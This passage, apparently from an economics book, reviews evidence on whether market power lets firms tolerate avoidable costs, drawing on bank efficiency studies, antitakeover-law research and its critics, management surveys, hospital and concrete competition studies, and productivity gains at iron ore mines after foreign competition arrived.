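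Berger and Hannan found that banks in more concentrated markets were less efficient. They then compared the rectangle of wasted cost with the triangle of lost purchases, as Leibenstein had done with assumed numbers. They estimated that the waste due to concentration was several times as large as the loss from high prices.

Maudos and Fernández de Guevara list Berger and Hannan's reasons for expecting this result. Besides the quiet life and expense preference, these include the cost of protecting the bank's market power. The last reason is that an incompetent manager can keep her job because the bank still makes a profit, so costs are high even though she is doing her best and has not chosen a quiet life.

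If market power raises costs, a merger between neighboring banks can save little even when it removes duplicate branches. Suppose closing branches saves 5 percent of costs, but weaker competition lets costs rise by 4 percent. The merged bank then saves only about 1 percent. Berger and Hannan suggested that this could explain why mergers between local rivals had generally not made banks more efficient.

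### Efficient banks that win market share

Demsetz's work on large firms suggests that causation may run the other way. An efficient bank can offer customers better rates, so it grows and its market becomes more concentrated. Economists call this the efficient-structure hypothesis. It predicts lower costs in concentrated markets, an effect that can mask any increase in costs from managerial slack.

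Suppose one bank in town A has costs of 80 per unit of business and holds most of the market, while four equal banks in town B have costs of 90. Dominance makes the bank in town A careless, and its costs rise to 85. Market power has raised its costs by 5, but a researcher who compares the two towns will find that costs are 5 lower in the concentrated market.

Berger and Hannan found lower efficiency in concentrated markets despite this bias. But other biases could exaggerate the effect. For example, a thinly populated county may have room for only two banks and also be expensive to serve. In *Using Efficiency Measures to Distinguish* (1997), Berger and Hannan compared several explanations of why banks in concentrated markets earn more. They found more support for the traditional view that concentration weakens competition than for Demsetz's view. They also found some support for the quiet-life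 hypothesis, but no theory fit the data fully.

Researchers can try to separate the two directions of causation with an instrument, something that changes a bank's market power but does not affect its efficiency in any other way. A law that lets outside banks enter a state might qualify. Suppose such a law lowers the Lerner index of local banks by 0.10 and their costs then fall by 2 percent. The researcher concludes that a 0.10 increase in the index adds about 2 percent to costs. Demsetz's mechanism can't explain the fall if the banks' efficiency was unrelated to the passage of the law. But the estimate is wrong if the law also lowered costs in another way, such as by letting banks combine their back offices across state lines.

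### Higher margins and lower costs in Europe

Maudos and Fernández de Guevara tested the quiet-life hypothesis on banks in the 15 countries then in the European Union, from 1993 to 2002. They preferred the Lerner index to concentration as a measure of market power, and calculated it separately for loans and deposits. Doubling a bank's Lerner index for loans was associated with a 0.29 percent increase in cost efficiency, and doubling its index for deposits with a 0.05 percent increase. These effects are tiny, but Hicks's theory predicts the opposite sign, so they rejected the hypothesis.

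They suggested several explanations. A bank close to its borrowers may have market power over them and also spend less on monitoring them. A profitable bank may be more cautious and choose safer loans, which need less monitoring. A bank with few rivals may also cut its costs by giving customers worse service, in which case it would look efficient only because its accounts leave out what the customers lose.

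The result may also be partly arithmetical, because the formula for marginal cost uses each bank's operating costs. Waste therefore lowers both a bank's Lerner index and its efficiency score, so the two move together even if market power caused the waste. Comparing each bank with itself over time, as Maudos and Fernández de Guevara did, does not remove this problem.

When they used concentration instead, the results depended on the product. Moving from Germany's loan market (HHI of 180) to Finland's (2,384) would raise efficiency by 9 percent. Moving from Germany's deposit market (188) to the Dutch one (3,196) would lower it by 12 percent. These national figures are rough because banks mostly compete locally. The HHI and the Lerner index were almost uncorrelated, so studies that use different measures may disagree because they are measuring different things.

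The relative size of the losses also differed between Europe and the United States. In the 15 European countries, the deadweight-loss triangle came to 0.54 percent of GDP in 2002, more than the 0.4 percent lost to bank inefficiency from all causes. For the United States, Berger and Hannan had estimated that inefficiency due to concentration alone cost several times as much as the triangle.

### Cost efficiency and profit efficiency

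Koetter, Kolari and Spierdijk (2012), in *Enjoying the quiet life under deregulation?*, addressed both the arithmetical problem and the direction of causation. They studied a large sample of US commercial banks and adjusted the Lerner index to include rents that a bank could have earned but didn't. In a simplified example, a bank that charges 100 and spends 95, but could have spent 80, has a conventional index of 0.05 and an adjusted one of 0.20. The adjusted indices were significantly larger than the conventional ones and rose over time.

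Using instrumental variables, Koetter and colleagues rejected the quiet-life hypothesis for costs. They did find support for it in profits, because banks with more market power fell further short of the profit they could have made.

A bank can forgo profit without wasting anything in production. Suppose it could charge 100 without losing customers, and its cost per unit is 80, the lowest possible. If its manager neglects to update an old price of 92, the bank forgoes 8 per unit but has no X-inefficiency. This behavior is close to what Hicks described, since his monopolist stops short of the most profitable price and output. It gives less support to the idea that market power lets firms keep avoidable costs.

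The finding has not gone unchallenged. In 2014, Diego Restrepo-Tobón published an article that repeated the question in its title and answered "not quite".

Al-Jarrah and Gharaibeh (2009), in *The efficiency cost of market power in banking*, repeated Berger and Hannan's test on Jordanian banks and found no significant effect, though they had only five years of data. *New Estimates of the Lerner Index of Market Power for U.S. Banks*, which covers 2001 to 2018, finds that the index can be seriously wrong if researchers choose the wrong formula for costs or profits, or ignore inefficiency. The bank studies therefore leave it uncertain whether market power raises costs.

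### What a business combination law does

Bank studies mostly compare banks that differ in many ways besides market power. State antitakeover laws seemed closer to an experiment because they weakened one source of pressure on managers at a known date.

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires control of a company against the wishes of its board. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed much of the price and repaid the loans by selling parts of the company. Thirty states passed business combination laws between 1985 and 1991 that made this harder. Once a buyer's stake exceeds a threshold, these laws bar mergers, asset sales and certain other deals between the buyer and the company for three to five years, unless the board approved in advance. Suppose a buyer borrows 800 to acquire a company and plans to repay 500 by selling a division at once. If the law blocks the sale, the buyer has to carry the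 whole debt for years, and lenders may refuse to finance the bid.

A state's antitakeover law applies to companies incorporated there, wherever their offices and factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, could therefore separate a law's effect from that of a local boom or recession by comparing changes at factories that faced the same local economy but whose owners were incorporated in different states. For example, if a company incorporated in Delaware and one incorporated in California both had factories in New York, Delaware's 1988 law protected only the Delaware company's managers.

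### Wages, plants and productivity

They followed the plants of about 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995. After a company came under a business combination law:

- Production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent, and white-collar wages by about 4 percent.
- The chance that it would close or sell a given plant fell by about 2 percentage points a year, from an average of 9 percent.
- The rate at which it built or bought plants also fell by about 2 points, from an average of nearly 7 percent.
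- Its plants dropped by more than one percentile in their industries' productivity rankings, and their return on capital fell by about 0.8 points.

The companies did not grow, and their managers opened fewer plants, whereas empire builders would have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the managers were avoiding difficult work. Closing a plant means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among managers. Managers may also pay higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. The one sign of empire building was that employment in head offices and other support offices rose by roughly 10 percent.

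The timing seemed to support a causal interpretation. Wages and productivity had hardly changed in the year before a law passed, and the effects were largest two or more years afterward. But some results were fragile. The increase in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant when Bertrand and Mullainathan compared only companies from states that eventually passed a law. The fall in return on capital nearly disappeared when they allowed for large and small plants having good and bad years at different times.

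### The same laws in concentrated industries

These results concern pressure from investors. Giroud and Mueller asked whether the laws had a different effect on companies that also faced little competition. They studied 10,960 companies over the same 20 years. Their main measure was return on assets, defined as operating profit before depreciation divided by total assets.

After the antitakeover laws passed, return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, from a typical level of 7.4 percent. It fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth.

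Higher costs seem to explain the lost profit. Overhead, input costs and wages all rose in concentrated industries but not in competitive ones. Capital spending, asset growth and acquisitions did not change, so Giroud and Mueller found no empire building. They inferred that protected managers had stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. They warned that the wage result was weak, because few companies reported wages and the figures were noisy.

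Share prices also fell around the first newspaper reports of an antitakeover law. Companies in the most concentrated third of industries lost 0.67 percent of their value, while the loss in the least concentrated third was small and statistically insignificant.

If these estimates are right, either rivals or the threat of a takeover can keep costs down, and costs rise when a company faces neither. That would fit the evidence from British manufacturers that a strong shareholder can substitute for competition. Competitive industries could still have slack, since Giroud and Mueller measured only the change after the laws passed.

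Giroud and Mueller's data on actual takeovers are harder to interpret. The laws did not significantly reduce takeovers on average, and the only significant decline was in competitive industries, where the laws had hardly affected profits. They argued that in concentrated industries the laws made takeovers harder but the additional slack made them more rewarding, so the two effects offset each other. That is possible, but the takeover figures for those industries would look the same if the laws had done nothing.

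### The poison pill objection

Corporate lawyers had long dismissed these antitakeover laws as irrelevant because companies already had a stronger defense, the poison pill. A pill gives every shareholder except a hostile buyer the right to buy new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a threshold.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, and a hostile buyer holds 20 of them. The other shareholders can now buy two new shares for each one they own, at the half price of 5 each. If they all do, the company has 260 shares and is worth 1,800, including the 800 they paid in. The buyer's stake falls from 20 percent to less than 8 percent, and its value from 200 to 138.

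Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, reported that no buyer had ever acquired a company with a poison pill in place. A board can adopt a pill at short notice and without a shareholder vote, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. About half of all listed US companies are incorporated there, so their managers already had a stronger defense than the law provided. In six other states, including New York and New Jersey, court decisions between 1986 and 1989 held or strongly suggested that this kind of pill was invalid, so the laws could have mattered more there. But Catan and Kahan found few hostile bids for companies with a statute and no usable pill, and the statute did not stop the takeover in any of them.

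Giroud and Mueller found almost the same link between concentration and falling profits when they left out the companies that Delaware's law protected, so their result does not depend on Delaware. But if poison pills had made the law redundant there, the effect should have been stronger in other states. Either the law did add protection in Delaware, or the estimates reflect something other than protection from takeovers.

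Catan and Kahan also reexamined three of the finance studies in detail, and the effects disappeared once they corrected the statistical models. They found errors in the records of when states adopted the laws and which companies the laws covered. They thought researchers chose these laws partly because they made it easy to produce a study. In the published version, Catan and Kahan concluded that "decades of empirical studies have yielded little empirical knowledge."

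### Karpoff and Wittry's partial defense

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accepted much of this criticism but thought researchers could still learn from the laws if they accounted for the legal context. For example, an earlier generation of antitakeover laws gave managers very strong protection until the US Supreme Court effectively invalidated them in 1982. Studies with data starting in 1976 had treated the years before that ruling as unprotected. For a company incorporated in Massachusetts, which passed its business combination law in 1989, about half of the years treated as unprotected were among the most protected.

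Karpoff and Wittry retested seven outcomes, adding controls for the earlier laws, other antitakeover laws, important court rulings and companies that had lobbied for protection. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, reproduced their estimates from the same data. The table gives the estimated effect of a business combination law in percentage points. All seven effects in the basic model are significant at the 10 percent level or better.

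| Outcome | Basic model | With legal context | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −1.7 | −0.8 | No |
| Capital spending / assets | +0.3 | +0.2 | No |
| Growth of plant and equipment | −1.6 | −0.8 | No |
| Growth of assets | −4.4 | −4.1 | Yes |
| Cash / assets | −0.8 | −0.5 | No |
| Overhead / assets | +1.8 | +1.1 | Yes |
| Debt / assets | +2.3 | +2.0 | Yes |

The surviving increase in overhead is what the quiet-life hypothesis predicts. The 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, also reports that none of the seven effects was significant among companies that had their own takeover defenses. Five of the effects came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the law, perhaps because they already expected trouble.

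Karpoff and Wittry found that laws explicitly authorizing poison pills mattered at least as much as business combination laws. They argued that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so having one available doesn't stop every bid and other laws can still add protection. Baker doubts this because managers who rely on a statute are also refusing a bid, which gives investors the same reason to punish them.

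### Baker's reanalysis

Baker also tested the statistical method that nearly all these studies use. The method compares companies that have just come under a law with all others, including those whose states passed a law earlier. Its estimates can be badly wrong if the effect of a law grows over time.

Suppose a law lowers a company's return on assets by 1 point in the law's first year and by another 2 points in its second. State A's law starts in 1988 and state B's in 1989. During 1989, companies from B lose 1 point and companies from A lose another 2. A researcher who uses A's companies as the comparison group for B's would conclude that B's law raised returns by 1 point, when it actually lowered them by 1 point.

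Baker first corrected errors in the companies' recorded states of incorporation, and the results did not weaken. He then traced the effects year by year, from five years before each law to five years after. Many of the differences had begun before the law passed or did not appear during those years. When he also excluded already protected companies from the comparison group, most estimates for business combination laws were close to zero.

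The evidence was slightly stronger for laws authorizing poison pills, with signs of more debt, higher overhead and a brief fall in profits. These signs also faded when he applied a stricter method to those three outcomes. The November 2025 version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, still finds "scant evidence" of a consistent and reliable effect.

Chance may explain some of the earlier findings. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that used these laws. If researchers test 100 outcomes that a law does not affect, about five will look significant at the usual 5 percent level.

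### What survives

Baker's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In one version of his strictest test, he estimates that laws authorizing poison pills lowered return on assets by 0.7 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1.7. That range includes both zero and the average drop that Giroud and Mueller reported for business combination laws.

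He tested company-wide outcomes averaged over all industries. He did not rerun Bertrand and Mullainathan's results on wages and plant closures, or Giroud and Mueller's comparison of concentrated and competitive industries. Those findings still deserve much less weight than they once had, because they depend on the same laws and similar comparisons. The comparison between industries is the part that concerns market power, so testing it with the newer methods would be valuable.

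Baker's criticism applies less to the share-price reactions because they cover only the time around the first news of a law. They suggest that investors expected the laws to hurt companies in concentrated industries, but they can't show that costs later rose.

If poison pills had already removed most of the threat of a takeover, the laws could have had no effect even if managers do respond to that threat. In that case, studies of the laws can't show how managers respond when the threat weakens. The studies of the concrete industry by Backus and by Imahie and his colleagues are stronger evidence on market power, because they compare plants or periods that faced different levels of competition.

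## Competition and the quality of management

Accounting records show what a firm spends but not how its managers run it. In a project now called the World Management Survey, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and their colleagues have interviewed factory managers since 2004 and graded every firm's practices against the same written standard. Using a common standard means the survey can detect bad management that a whole industry shares, which frontier estimates miss.

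### How the survey scores a factory

For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007), Bloom and Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers graded each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices covering operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. The consultancy McKinsey had helped develop the grading scheme, but Bloom and Van Reenen took no money from McKinsey and excluded its clients.

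One question is whether, if two people joined the company five years ago and one was much better than the other, the better one would be promoted faster. A firm scores 1 if it promotes people mainly for length of service, and 5 if it actively identifies, develops and promotes its best performers. At one British firm that scored 1, nearly everyone was promoted at the same pace, and managers were afraid to change this because older employees would resent it. Another British firm, which scored 5, gave each employee a colored light, from red for poor performance to blue for someone who could rise two levels. It also assessed its managers every quarter on their plans for developing staff.

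Managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them. The interviewers described the call as "a piece of work", asked open questions, and pressed for examples until they could grade what the firm actually did. The interviewers knew the company's name but not its financial results. Each interviewer spoke to more than 50 firms on average, so Bloom and Van Reenen could adjust for harsh and generous graders. They also adjusted for the time of the call, because senior managers on Friday mornings received the highest scores and junior managers on Monday afternoons the lowest.

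To check reliability, a second interviewer called a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. In later waves of the survey, the same check on 222 firms gave a correlation of 0.51, so a single firm's score is only a rough measure of its management.

Bloom and Van Reenen also tested whether managers described their firms too favorably because the firms were doing well. That would have raised the scores of firms whose productivity had recently grown, but those firms did not score significantly higher. Higher scores went with higher productivity, higher profits and a lower risk of bankruptcy. Firms at the upper quartile of scores were 3.2 to 7.5 percent more productive than firms at the lower quartile, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

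### Rivals, imports and profit margins

About 7 percent of the firms scored 2 or less. They barely monitored production, set poor targets and gave employees little reason to do well. Bloom and Van Reenen suspected that weak competition helped such firms survive, and measured competition in three ways. The table shows how scores differed between firms in the same country and industry, after adjusting for size, age and other characteristics.

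| Measure of competition | Difference | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors, as the manager reports it | Five or more instead of one to four | +0.14 |
| Imports relative to domestic production | Twice as high | +0.12 |
| Average profit margin of other firms in the industry | 2 percentage points lower | +0.02 |

All three relationships are statistically significant. The scores are averages over the 18 practices, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the lower and upper quartiles is 0.97. Having five or more competitors is associated with a score that is higher by about a seventh of that gap. The difference was clearer among the worst-managed firms, since only 4.2 percent of firms with five or more competitors scored 2 or less.

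Ownership mattered more than competition among firms whose chief executive was the eldest son of the owning family, which scored 0.32 lower than others. Bloom and Van Reenen suggested that some families accept lower returns for the satisfaction of running the business themselves. Firms run by eldest sons were somewhat rarer among those that reported more competitors, as one would expect if competition makes lower returns harder to sustain.

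The number of competitors is the least reliable of the three measures because managers report it. A manager who follows the market closely may both run a better plant and know of more rivals than a complacent one. The count can also mislead because tougher competition may leave fewer firms, as in Raith's model. The import and profit measures do not depend on managers' awareness of their rivals, and they give results in the same direction.

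Well-managed firms may also choose competitive markets because they expect to do well there. Bloom and Van Reenen thought reverse causation, as in Demsetz's argument, was more likely to hide the effect of competition than to exaggerate it, because good management raises profits and keeps out imports and rivals. They also used import and profit figures from 1995 to 1999, several years before the interviews. But management practices change slowly, so a firm that scored well in 2004 may already have been well run when it chose its market. Stronger evidence requires changes in competition that firms did not choose.

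### The later surveys and the 30 percent estimate

By 2014, the survey had covered 11,383 firms in 34 countries. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) used these data to follow each country's industries as competition changed. It measured competition partly by imports from China, which grew largely because China joined the World Trade Organization and richer countries removed quotas. Poor management in local factories is unlikely to have caused those policy changes.

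When competition rose by one standard deviation, management scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations if competition was measured by profit margins, 0.05 if by Chinese imports, and 0.02 if by all imports. These effects are small. In an experiment at Indian textile firms, raising the management score by one standard deviation increased productivity by about 10 percent. At that rate, even the largest of these effects would raise productivity by only about 0.6 percent.

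Management itself seems to matter much more. Bloom and colleagues estimated that it accounts for about 30 percent of the average gap between the United States and other countries in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. The share ranged from 6 percent for Zambia to 52 percent for France. Greece, for example, scored 1.3 standard deviations below the United States on management. If each standard deviation raises productivity by 10 percent, matching the US score would raise Greek productivity by 13 percent, about a third of the 37.5 percent productivity gap.

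Bloom and colleagues compared firms near the top and bottom of each country's productivity range. Management accounted for 28 percent of the gap in the United States and an average of 19 percent across the countries with suitable data. All these estimates assume that the 10 percent effect holds everywhere, but a car plant in Germany may gain less from better management than a textile mill in India.

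### Whether the survey rewards one style

Management scores rise with both productivity and competition, and there would be no reason for them to do so if every firm had already chosen the practices that suited it best. Some practices that look bad may still suit a particular firm. Promotion by seniority, for example, could be sensible where colleagues have to share knowledge and would otherwise compete with one another. Bloom and colleagues could not detect any difference between countries in how strongly scores were correlated with productivity. Foreign-owned plants also scored well in almost every country, which suggests that many of the practices work in different cultures.

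The objection is stronger for individual practices. In the 2007 study, five of the 18 practices had no significant relationship with productivity, including removing poor performers. Industries that spend heavily on research scored relatively better on managing people, while those with a lot of machinery scored relatively better on monitoring and targets.

Documenting and fixing production problems was among the practices most strongly associated with productivity. At a German firm that scored 5 on this practice, employees filmed critical production steps and entered every problem in a database, and a manager had to review and sign off each one. A frontier study might count the hours spent on this work as waste.

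### Hospitals in marginal constituencies

Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, used differences in competition that hospital managers did not choose. In England, the central government decides which public hospitals open and close, and it rarely closes one where the governing party expects a tight election, because voters might punish the party. These marginal areas therefore tend to have more hospitals than they otherwise would, for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are managed.

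Bloom, Propper and colleagues used political marginality as an instrument for the number of nearby hospitals. They measured management with a version of the factory survey, which has now covered more than 20,000 organizations, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Healthcare*. In the 2010 version of the study, they estimated that one more rival hospital raised the management score by a third of a standard deviation and reduced deaths among emergency heart-attack patients by 10.7 percent.

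That effect is much larger than those for manufacturers, but a new hospital nearby is also a much larger change than a few more imports. The estimate would be wrong if governments also gave marginal areas other help, such as extra money, that improved management.

The closure rule also makes selection an unlikely explanation. If governments tend to close the worst-run hospitals, marginal areas should keep more of these hospitals and have lower average scores. Their higher scores suggest that managers responded to having rivals. However, public hospitals have no shareholders, so the result provides little evidence on how competition combines with pressure from owners.

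### Better managers or fewer bad firms

Among manufacturers, selection is harder to rule out. Bloom and Van Reenen tested for both effects in 2007. Managers who faced more competition did not work significantly longer hours, though they may have worked harder during those hours. Management scores varied somewhat less in competitive industries, as they would if the worst firms had closed, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Bloom and Van Reenen concluded that their sample was too small to show how competition worked.

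In 2016, Bloom and colleagues put more emphasis on competition moving business toward well-run firms. A management score one standard deviation higher went with 268 more employees in the United States but only 68 more in southern Europe, where they thought competition was weaker. The effect of competition on scores also looked larger when they gave large firms more weight, rising from 0.06 to 0.11 when they measured competition by profit margins. But that difference may be due to chance, because when they repeatedly resampled the data, the weighted estimate was larger than the unweighted one 84 percent of the time for profit margins and only 52 percent of the time for Chinese imports. These comparisons also did not separate firms that improved from badly run firms that closed.

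Stephen Nickell's 1996 study followed British manufacturers over time and found that productivity grew faster where competition was stronger. Growth within the same companies suggests that effort matters, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Companies with falling productivity are more likely to close and drop out of the data, and they may do so sooner in competitive markets.

Backus's study of ready-mix concrete separates the two effects more directly. Suppose five plants make 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 units from the same inputs. The average rises from 100 to 105 if competition closes the worst plant, and also if it makes every plant produce 5 more units. The best plant still makes 120 units in the first case, but makes 125 in the second. Selection, the closing of the worst plants, should therefore raise the bottom of the range and leave the top unchanged.

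Backus found that the most productive plants gained about as much from competition as the least productive ones. To remove the effect of selection, he also modeled each plant's decision to close, using its productivity in the previous census. To deal with reverse causation, he predicted the number of plants in each market from building permits and road spending, which raise demand for concrete.

A one-standard-deviation increase in competition, or about 85 percent more plants per square mile, raised output from the same inputs by 3.98 percent. Improvements within plants accounted for 3.39 percentage points of this, and the closure of unproductive plants accounted for 0.34. The remaining 0.25 points came from productive plants gaining a larger share of sales.

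These figures leave out about a third of concrete plants, which were too small to have to fill in the full census form and so had no usable data (Backus 2020, *Supplement to "Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?"*). If small plants are especially likely to close under pressure, Backus may have underestimated selection. But the Hokkaido cartel study also points to improvement within plants, and American iron ore mines became more productive when they faced new competition.

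Backus learned less about what the plants did differently. Those in more competitive markets specialized more in concrete. They also used more hours of management and other nonproduction work per hour of production work, so competition did not reduce overhead labor more than production labor. He found no evidence of how competition had raised productivity in a US census survey of management practices modeled on the World Management Survey, but this is a weak test because the survey data are from 2010 and his productivity figures end in 1992. He suggested that managers with few rivals might keep workers they do not need, or let more concrete harden inside their trucks.

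## How long market power lasts and how fast slack goes when it ends

A firm that relies on market power to cover avoidable costs can do so only while that power lasts. High profits often fade within a few years, but some firms stay sheltered from competition for decades. The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. When foreign competitors arrived in the early 1980s, the mines doubled their output per hour of work within a few years.

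### How quickly high profits fade

Economists usually measure the persistence of profits by relating each firm's profit rate to its own rate the year before:

πₜ = α + λπₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here π is the gap between the firm's profit rate and the average for all firms, λ is the share of last year's gap that carries over, and ε is chance. The gap tends toward α/(1 − λ). Suppose λ is 0.5 and a firm's profit rate is 20 points above average. If α is zero, the expected gap is 10 points next year, then 5, then 2.5. If α is 6, the expected gap is 16 points, then 14, then 13, and it keeps falling toward 12.

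Dennis Mueller, who pioneered this research in the 1970s and 1980s, found that much of the difference in profits among large American manufacturers disappeared quickly, but that some firms' profits seemed to stay above the average permanently.

Profits can also fall while market power lasts. If profit drops from 20 per unit to 5, a rival may have forced the firm's price down from 100 to 85, or the firm's costs may have gradually risen from 80 to 95.

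Turnover among leading firms avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on profit. James Bessen and his colleagues reported in 2020 that a leading American firm's chance of losing its position rose from 1970 to about 2000, then fell sharply. They linked the change to large firms' investment in their own software. By Demsetz's argument, though, low turnover may mean only that the leaders are efficient.

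### Whether markups have risen

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger's estimate that the average US markup has risen depends on how they measured markups. They calculated each firm's markup as θ/s, where s is the share of revenue spent on variable inputs and θ is the percentage by which output grows when those inputs grow by 1 percent. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.70, the markup is 1.21.

Critics have questioned both numbers. The main estimates count only the "cost of goods sold" as variable, which leaves out most marketing and head-office spending. If a company shifts spending equal to 10 percent of its revenue from factory wages to marketing, s falls to 0.60 and the measured markup rises to 1.42, although total cost hasn't changed. James Traina included the omitted expenses in 2018 and found a much smaller rise in markups. De Loecker and his coauthors regard much of that spending as fixed overhead,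 which doesn't belong in s.

Steve Bond and three coauthors raised a problem with estimating θ in 2021. Company accounts usually record revenue, not the quantity produced. A firm with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so its revenue grows more slowly than its output. If researchers use revenue growth to estimate θ for a firm that maximizes profit, the formula gives a markup of 1, whatever the true markup is.

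Whether US concentration has risen depends on how researchers define the market. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and his colleagues found that it had risen nationally but fallen locally. When a national chain opens a store in a town where a competitor had the only one, the chain's national share grows and local customers have more choice.

Case studies are more informative about how long a particular firm stays protected and what it does when the protection ends, which these averages don't show.

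### A century of shelter on the Great Lakes

Schmitz (2005) studied the US and Canadian iron ore industries in *What Determines Productivity?*. Minnesota's mines sold almost all their ore to steelmakers around the Great Lakes. Ore is so cheap for its weight that freight can cost more than the ore, and this kept foreign mines out.

Brazil was the only serious potential rival. A Brazilian mine would ship to Chicago only if it could earn more there, after freight, than in Europe. Local mines could therefore keep Brazilian ore out as long as they charged less than

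European price + freight from Brazil to Chicago − freight from Brazil to Europe.

In 1994, the European price was $38.03 a ton. Freight from Brazil cost $24.35 to Chicago and $6.50 to Europe, so the ceiling was $55.88, or 47 percent above the European price.

In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore would have cost over 20 percent more in Chicago than local ore. Steel production then collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, and the price Brazilian mines received in Europe, net of freight, fell by over 25 percent between 1982 and 1984. At the 1994 freight rates, a 25 percent fall would lower the price ceiling that Brazilian ore set in Chicago from $55.88 to $48. Brazilian ore was soon on offer in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota ore. Minnesota's mines sold almost nothing in Europe, but they lost their protection partly because prices fell there.

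Minnesota's output of pellets, the small balls of processed ore that steelmakers buy, fell by about half between 1980 and 1982. Owners mothballed a quarter of the state's mines and closed the others temporarily while they considered shutting them for good.

Labor productivity showed little trend in the 1970s, but by 1987 Minnesota's pellet mines produced more than twice as much per hour of work as in 1980. In Canada, output per unit of materials rose nearly 60 percent from its 1981 level, and total factor productivity rose 48 percent. The mines became efficient enough to keep Brazilian ore out of the region.

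### Work rules that kept machines idle

Schmitz traced most of the improvement to changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators could not maintain their own machines or make simple repairs. *Mining for Missing Links* (Wirtz 2003) reports that the rules barred them even from changing a light bulb or a windshield wiper. Each repair worker belonged to one of nearly 30 job classes and could do only the work of that class. A welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done.

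The mines therefore needed more repair staff, and their machines stood idle for longer. While they were idle, the furnaces that baked the pellets kept burning at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and truck drivers usually left their engines running. If shorter stoppages let a mine produce for 16 hours a day instead of 12, it could make a third more ore with the same machines and about the same amount of furnace fuel.

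Shift changes wasted time too. Truck drivers handed over at a fixed building, so a truck could stand idle for 15 to 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Managers wanted the new driver to take over at the truck.

Many miners relaxed the rules voluntarily because their mines were close to shutting down, and new union contracts changed other rules. Some mines cut the number of repair classes to the low single digits. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it would need two fewer repair workers for every five operators who looked after their own machines.

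Total employment at Minntac halved, while output returned to its earlier level. Repair staff fell from about 50 percent of employment to about 25 percent, so for every 100 people who had worked there, the number doing repairs fell from about 50 to 12 or 13. At least three-quarters of the lost jobs were repair jobs.

### Mine closures, scale and new technology

Productivity could also have risen because the worst mines closed. Schmitz tested this with records from each Minnesota pellet mine. Closures never accounted for more than 7 percent of the industry's gain since 1980. Improvements within mines accounted for at least 73 percent in every year after the crisis began, and over 90 percent from 1990 onward.

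Most of the surviving mines produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980, so their productivity gains probably did not come from shrinking and working only their best deposits.

Technology in the iron ore industry improved only slightly, and investment was at record lows relative to output. The US steel industry adopted much more new technology in the 1980s, yet its labor productivity rose by 63 percent, compared with 103 percent in iron ore. Better workers don't explain the gain either. In Canada, hours worked fell by 46 percent between 1981 and 1990, while labor adjusted for workers' age and education fell by 43 percent, so the average worker's skills had improved only a little.

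Differences between mines also suggest that the work rules affected productivity. The Reserve mine reopened without a union in 1990, and within a few years it produced about four times as much per hour as in 1980. Output per hour at the other surviving mines rose to at most three times its 1980 level. However, Schmitz could not measure the voluntary changes at each mine, and he told Wirtz that it was hard to say exactly how much the work rules contributed.

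### Countries where mines faced no threat

Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared iron ore producers around the world. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but hardly at all around the Pacific. Most Atlantic ore producers doubled their labor productivity, while Pacific producers gained little.

An earlier version, *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2000), grouped countries by the danger that their mines would close. Labor productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent over the decade where the danger was large, but rose little or not at all where there was none.

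Brazil was an exception among the Atlantic producers, as its mines did not become more productive. They had to find new customers when steel production collapsed, but their costs were low enough that they were in little danger of closing. This suggests that the threat of closure matters more than rivalry in general. Brazil's mines may also have had less slack to remove.

At American carmakers in the 1980s, restrictive work rules similarly lasted longest in plants that made large cars and trucks, which faced the least competition from imports.

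### Why nobody had changed the rules earlier

Competition between local mines had not removed the waste, because any new mine had to open where the ore was and deal with the same union and towns. When Inland Steel opened a mine in the late 1970s, it had essentially the same union contract and taxes as neighboring mines.

Workers and towns shared the mines' rents. The United Steelworkers won attractive pay and benefits, and mining towns collected a tax of about 10 percent of the value of a mine's ore. Before investors built the pellet mines, they demanded and got changes to Minnesota's constitution that limited how heavily the mines could be taxed.

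However, Wirtz explains that steel companies themselves introduced the narrow job classes around 1900, partly to make skilled repair workers more dependent on their employers. Workers opposed the classes at first, but the two sides switched positions over the following decades.

The rules may have survived because workers took part of the rents as easier work. Schmitz, who described the rules' effect as "money being flushed down the toilet", thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because workers who want more rest don't need the machines to stop too.

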